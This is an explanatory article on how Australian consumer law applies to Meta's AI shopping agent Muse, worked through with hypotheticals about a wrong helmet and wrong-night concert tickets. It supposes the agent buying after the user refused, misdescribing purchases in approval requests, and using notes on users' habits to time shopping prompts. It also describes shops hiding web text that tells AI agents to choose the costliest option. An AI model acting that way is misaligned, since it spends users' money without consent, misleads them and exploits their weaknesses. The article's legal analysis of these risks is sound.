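The ACL attaches promises called consumer guarantees to most things people buy for their own use. Goods must be safe and free from defects, match their description, and suit any purpose the buyer told the shop about. If the helmet's buckle breaks in the first week, Leah can claim from the shop even though software placed the order. She can choose a refund or a replacement if the failure is major, but the shop can choose to repair the helmet instead if it is minor.

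A sound adult helmet that matches its listing meets these guarantees, even though her son can't wear it. The guarantees don't cover choosing the wrong product, and the ACL has no general cooling-off period for online shopping. The shop can therefore refuse a refund unless its own returns policy allows one.

The answer could change if Muse told the shop what the helmet was for. Suppose Muse asks the shop's chatbot whether the helmet will fit an eight-year-old, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. Leah could argue that she had made her purpose known through Muse and relied on the chatbot's reply. An ordinary checkout form has nowhere to state the buyer's purpose, so an agent that only fills in forms gives its user less protection than one that asks questions.

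A shop couldn't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a small business that pays A$1,000 a month for a chatbot that misleads its customers. The business is liable to those customers, but it may be able to recover money from the chatbot's supplier.

### Whether the free version counts

Leah's rights against Meta depend first on whether Muse is a good or a service, because different guarantees apply to each. The ACL counts computer software as goods, but the Australian Treasury acknowledged that products mixing software, hardware and online services are hard to classify, and that a court has to characterise the transaction as a whole. Muse is probably a service, since the app is mostly a way to reach an agent that runs on Meta's computers.

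That classification matters most to people on the free plan. Under the ACL, a consumer acquires goods by buying, exchanging, leasing or hiring them, which may leave out a free download, but acquires services by accepting them.

The ACL probably covers free users of Muse, though no court appears to have decided this for a free AI agent. The ACL does not generally treat a donation as a supply, unless the donor makes it for promotional purposes. Meta would struggle to describe Muse as a donation, because it sells paid plans to the same people and by default trains its models on their interactions. Even if a court accepted that description, the promotional exception would probably apply, because the free version promotes the paid one.

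Paying subscribers have a simpler case, and they can also seek a refund of their subscription if the service has a major failure. Free users have no subscription fee to recover, so they would need compensation for the loss that Muse caused.

### What counts as reasonable care by an agent

Meta must provide its services with due care and skill. The law normally implies a similar promise into a contract, but Meta can't exclude this one.

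A court could judge care by Meta's conduct, including how the company designed, tested and monitored Muse and what it did about known faults. Or it could compare Muse's work with that of a competent human assistant, who would rarely order an adult helmet after Leah had asked for a child's.

The second standard is much harder on Meta, though it has some appeal because Meta advertises an agent that takes work off people's hands, and users care more about the work than the engineering. A court would probably start with Meta's conduct, because the guarantee concerns the care a supplier takes, and a careful supplier's AI can still make occasional errors. The court could still infer carelessness from a mistake that a simple check would have caught, such as a date on an order that differs from the date in the user's request.

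Leah's better claim may be that the service was not fit for its purpose. When a consumer makes known the result she wants, the service must be of a kind and quality that could reasonably be expected to achieve it. Leah told Muse that she wanted a child's helmet. This claim wouldn't require her to prove that anyone at Meta was careless.

She wouldn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model either. According to the Australian Treasury, a consumer seeking a remedy from a supplier for a failed guarantee has to show that a malfunction occurred, but doesn't have to identify its precise cause. Her message and the order confirmation would be good initial evidence of the malfunction.

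Meta could reply that "reasonably" leaves room for error, so an agent that gets nearly every purchase right is fit for shopping even if it got this one wrong. It could also reply that the guarantee does not apply where it was unreasonable for the consumer to rely on the supplier's skill. Meta warns that Muse makes mistakes, and it asked Leah to approve the order.

The second reply, like Meta's answer to a negligence claim, is much weaker if the approval request misdescribed the helmet. Meta also has a defence to the consumer law claim if the failure happened only because of someone else, such as a shop that listed an adult helmet as a child's.

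### Losses and disclaimers

If Meta breached either guarantee, Leah could recover the reasonably foreseeable losses that the breach caused, which should include the same postage and replacement costs as a contract claim. The Australian Treasury pointed out that a consumer seeking damages in a court or tribunal has to prove that the malfunction caused her loss, which is harder than proving that the malfunction happened.

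Compensation for disappointment is unlikely here too. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court allowed it for a passenger whose river cruise became largely a bus trip, but Scenic had promised him an enjoyable holiday.

A disclaimer can't remove these rights. Section 64 of the ACL voids any contract term to the extent that it excludes, restricts or modifies the guarantees or the supplier's liability for breaching them. That would defeat an "as is" clause and a cap that limited Leah's compensation to the fees she had paid. Suppliers may limit their liability for services that people don't ordinarily acquire for personal or household use, but Meta markets Muse as a personal agent.

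A specific warning could still help Meta. If Leah received a warning from Muse that it couldn't confirm the helmet's size and that she should check it, she would have trouble showing that she reasonably relied on Muse to get the size right. The guarantee would remain in place, but the warning would change what she could reasonably expect.

### Claims about control and approval

The ACL also bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A company can breach the ban even if it acts honestly and takes reasonable care. Some contributors to the Australian Treasury's review worried that this would discourage businesses from adopting AI, which sometimes makes things up, but the Treasury saw no reason to relax the rule.

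Meta's promise that Muse needs approval for every purchase is easy to test, because it would be wrong in Leah's case if Muse bought something after she had refused. Since the promise is partly about how Muse will behave in future, the legal question would be whether Meta had reasonable grounds for making it. Meta would have to produce some evidence of those grounds, most obviously its test results.

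The claim that people stay in control of their agent is vaguer, so it is harder to prove false. A court would consider how ordinary users would understand it. Few would expect control over every step, but many might expect an agent to ask before agreeing to a price or giving out an address. The Toronto keyboard seller expected this even though he had chosen "Allow Always". An Australian court would have to decide whether the wording of that permission corrected the impression Meta's advertising gave.

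Two Meta subsidiaries have already lost a similar case. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered them to pay A$10 million each over Onavo Protect, a free app that they had promoted as protecting users' data without adequately disclosing that Meta would use the data for its own commercial purposes. The case shows that companies can be liable for misleading claims about a free product, though it doesn't show that Meta's claims about Muse are misleading.

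A business can also mislead customers by leaving something out. The Australian Treasury considered a shop's chatbot that recommends appliances only from the shop's own range. The chatbot doesn't have to mention that a rival is cheaper, but the shop may break the law if it lets customers expect a comparison of every seller. The same reasoning could apply to Muse, which can't check Amazon and some other companies because they block it. Meta would reduce its legal risk if Muse named the big sellers it couldn't check.

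It is less clear whether Muse's own statements count as Meta's. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in sponsored search results, because ordinary users would understand that it was only passing on what advertisers said. Meta could make the same argument when Muse quotes a shop's listing. That argument would be much weaker if the listing was right and Muse misdescribed it, because the mistake would not have come from the shop.

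Leah could sue for loss that the misleading conduct caused. But in a claim under the general ban, a court can reduce her damages if she contributed to the loss by failing to take reasonable care, for example by not reading the approval request.

### Unfair terms

A court can strike down an unfair term in a standard-form consumer contract and impose penalties on the company that used it. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, is not reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests, and would cause detriment if the company relied on it.

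A clause in Meta's Australian terms for Muse like the one for Moltbook, making users solely responsible for everything the agent does, would be open to legal challenge. Meta has a legitimate interest in not paying for its users' bad instructions, but protecting that interest doesn't require making users responsible for faults in Meta's software, which they can neither see nor fix. A clause covering only what the user asked for or approved would be much easier to defend.

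Shops could face the same question if they copied Unity's rule that customers are responsible for any agent using their account. A shop can't see what Leah told Muse, so it has a good reason to hold her to orders that appear to come from her. That reason is weaker if the shop knows the order is a mistake, or if she has already reported that an attacker controls her account. A clause that still made her pay in those cases would probably be too broad.

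### Reaching a company in California

The ACL can apply to a foreign company that carries on business in Australia. The leading example is *ACCC v Valve* (2016). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Valve, the American company behind the video game store Steam, for telling Australian customers they had no right to refunds.

Valve argued that it did not carry on business in Australia and that Washington State law governed its contracts. The Federal Court agreed that Washington law governed the contracts but held that the consumer guarantees applied anyway. It also found that Valve did carry on business in Australia, where it had about 2.2 million accounts, its own servers and regular expenses. Valve later had to pay a A$3 million penalty, and it lost its appeal in 2017.

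Meta would be in a weaker position than Valve, for the same reasons it would struggle to deny an Australian link under the Privacy Act. Leah would therefore probably keep the consumer guarantees despite a clause choosing Californian law.

A clause requiring her to sue in California might fail as well. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), a case about a COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship, the High Court struck down a term that barred a passenger from joining a class action. It then refused to send his claim to the American courts named in his contract.

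These cases establish that the law applies to companies like Meta, but a claim over one helmet may not be worth the trouble. The ACCC brought the case against Valve, but it doesn't usually resolve individual disputes, so Leah would probably have to go to a tribunal herself and then, if Meta didn't pay, enforce an order against a foreign company. Even ordinary complaints can be hard to resolve. The Australian Treasury cited a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had acted on a recent problem had not yet had it resolved.

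### Treasury's review and what followed

In October 2024 the government asked for views on whether the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) was adequate for AI, and the Australian Treasury published its final report a year later. The main one of Treasury's six findings was that the ACL's broad principles are generally well adapted to the risks of AI products. It also found the existing remedies appropriate.

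The review found some uncertainty over definitions. It suggested adding digital products to the things the ACL expressly lists as goods, and clarifying who manufactures them. The current definition of a manufacturer includes someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", which doesn't clearly describe a company that trains an AI model.

Meta both makes Muse and supplies it to most users. A second company would be involved if someone bought Meta's AI glasses from an electronics shop and used Muse through them. The shop would be the supplier of the glasses and Meta the manufacturer. If the glasses were faulty, the buyer could seek a remedy from the shop, which could then recover its costs from Meta if Meta was at fault. The proposed amendment might not settle whether Muse would count as part of the glasses or as a separate service.

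The Australian Treasury also considered a proposed European directive that would have made proof easier by sometimes presuming a link between a company's fault and an AI system's failure. It found too little evidence that Australia needed a similar rule, and the European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. Without such a presumption, Australian users depend on whatever records the company lets them see, so Muse's activity log could be important.

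The review's confidence in the ACL seems justified for a shop that uses a chatbot to advise its customers, as in several of the review's examples. An agent that deals with other businesses on the customer's behalf is a harder case. The review accepted that agentic AI might require another look at how the law attributes conduct and knowledge to companies. That question matters less for the consumer guarantees and the ban on misleading conduct, because neither generally requires proof of what anyone at Meta knew.

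The government is still considering the subject but has not yet changed the law. Consumer affairs ministers agreed to keep monitoring the ACL, according to the Australian Treasury, and the Australian Government (2025) promised further review as agentic AI developed. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* listed "agentic commerce" (buying and selling through AI agents) as a risk for which the government would examine consumer law options. Assistant Minister Andrew Leigh is leading that work. The suggested changes to the definitions of goods and manufacturer do not appear to have become law by early December.

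### The ban on unfair trading from July 2027

The *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Act 2026*, a broader reform that could affect Muse, passed Parliament on 2 July 2026. Its bans don't start until 1 July 2027 (Australian Government, *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned*, 2026), so someone who loses money through Muse this Christmas can't rely on them.

According to the legal magazine LSJ, the general ban applies when a business manipulates a consumer or unreasonably distorts the environment in which she makes a decision, and this is likely to cause her detriment. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) noted that detriment could include wasted time or frustration, and that manipulation need not involve dishonesty. Business groups objected that this could catch ordinary marketing.

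Muse keeps notes on which prompts its users respond to, and these could become a problem for Meta under this test. Using them to time a late-night reminder to finish a tax return is probably harmless. But if Meta started earning money from purchases and Muse used those notes to time shopping suggestions, a regulator could reasonably ask whether Meta was exploiting people's weaknesses.

Shops could also try to manipulate the agent instead of the person, for example with web page text that tells AI agents to choose the most expensive option. Leah would never see the text, so it is hard to say the shop manipulated her. The second branch of the test fits better, because the shop would have distorted the information she used to decide. Parliament wrote the test mainly with deceptive screens in mind, and the courts will have to work out how it applies to deceptive instructions to software.

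The reform also covers fees that appear late in a purchase. Sellers will have to show charges such as booking fees alongside the base price, or explain how they calculate those charges. That should make it easier for Muse to compare ticket prices accurately, provided it reads the fees as well as the base price.

The ACCC will enforce the new bans. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, had named consumer protection in digital markets as an enforcement priority for 2026–27. That priority is broad enough to include shopping agents but is not specific to them.

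Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November, according to *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026). The duty probably does not reach ordinary purchases by agents, because it targets what Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* called "seriously harmful material and conduct".

### Concert tickets for the wrong night

Suppose Leah wants two tickets to a concert on Saturday, and Muse buys two for Friday at A$240 each. The seller's terms rule out refunds for a change of mind. Friday's concert goes ahead as advertised, so the seller has supplied what it promised and can normally keep the A$480. If the concert were cancelled, the seller would have to offer a remedy, whatever its terms said.

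Leah can reduce her loss by reselling the Friday tickets. If she gets A$300 for them, she loses A$180. If two equivalent Saturday tickets now cost A$560, she also loses the A$80 difference, for a total of A$260. The cause of the mistake determines how much of that she can recover.

| Cause | Who probably pays first | Whom Leah can claim from | Evidence | Uncertain step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah asked for Friday by mistake | Leah | Probably nobody | Her message, which counts against her | Whether a careful service would have questioned the date |
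| She asked for Saturday, but Muse chose Friday and the approval request said so | Leah | Meta | Her message, the approval request and the order confirmation | Whether she could still reasonably rely on Muse |
| The approval request said Saturday, but the tickets were for Friday | Leah | Meta, or the seller if its listing was wrong | A screenshot of the request, the listing and the confirmation | Whether Muse's description counts as Meta's own statement |
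| Leah refused the purchase, but Muse made it anyway | Her bank, once she disputes the payment | Her bank, then Meta for any remaining loss | The record of her refusal and her card statement | Whether the bank can treat Muse's payment as hers |

If Leah asked for the wrong night, she will probably bear the whole A$260. She might have an argument against Meta if Muse had access to her calendar, which showed she was working on Friday, and did not warn her. But an assistant that asked about every possible clash would soon become tiresome, and a court is unlikely to require that much care unless Meta had promised to check.

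The second case is the hardest. Muse plainly failed to produce the result Leah asked for, but she had a chance to stop it. For claims under the general ban on misleading conduct, the ACL lets a court divide the loss between a careless consumer and the company. It has no matching rule for the service guarantees, so a tribunal could have to choose between awarding the full A$260 and nothing. The outcome might depend on how Meta displayed the date. Leah would have a stronger case if the request showed "A$480" in large type and "Friday" in small type beneath it.

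Leah's claim against Meta is strongest in the third case, because the date she checked was wrong. She could rely on the guarantees and on the ban on misleading conduct, and should be able to seek the full A$260. If the seller's page had wrongly listed the Friday concert as Saturday's, she would have a better claim against the seller, because it would have misdescribed its own tickets. She should save the page before anyone corrects it.

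In the fourth case, the bank should refund the A$480 if the payment was unauthorised, which the bank may dispute. The seller would probably cancel the Friday tickets, leaving Leah nothing to resell. Her remaining loss would be the extra A$80 for Saturday, which she could claim from Meta by relying on its promise to seek approval for every purchase. Few people would go to a tribunal over A$80, so Meta may never have to pay it.

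Whatever caused the mistake, Leah's quickest remedy is probably to ask the ticket seller for an exchange while it still has Saturday seats. Muse can call customer service for its users, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), but she may now prefer to make the call herself.
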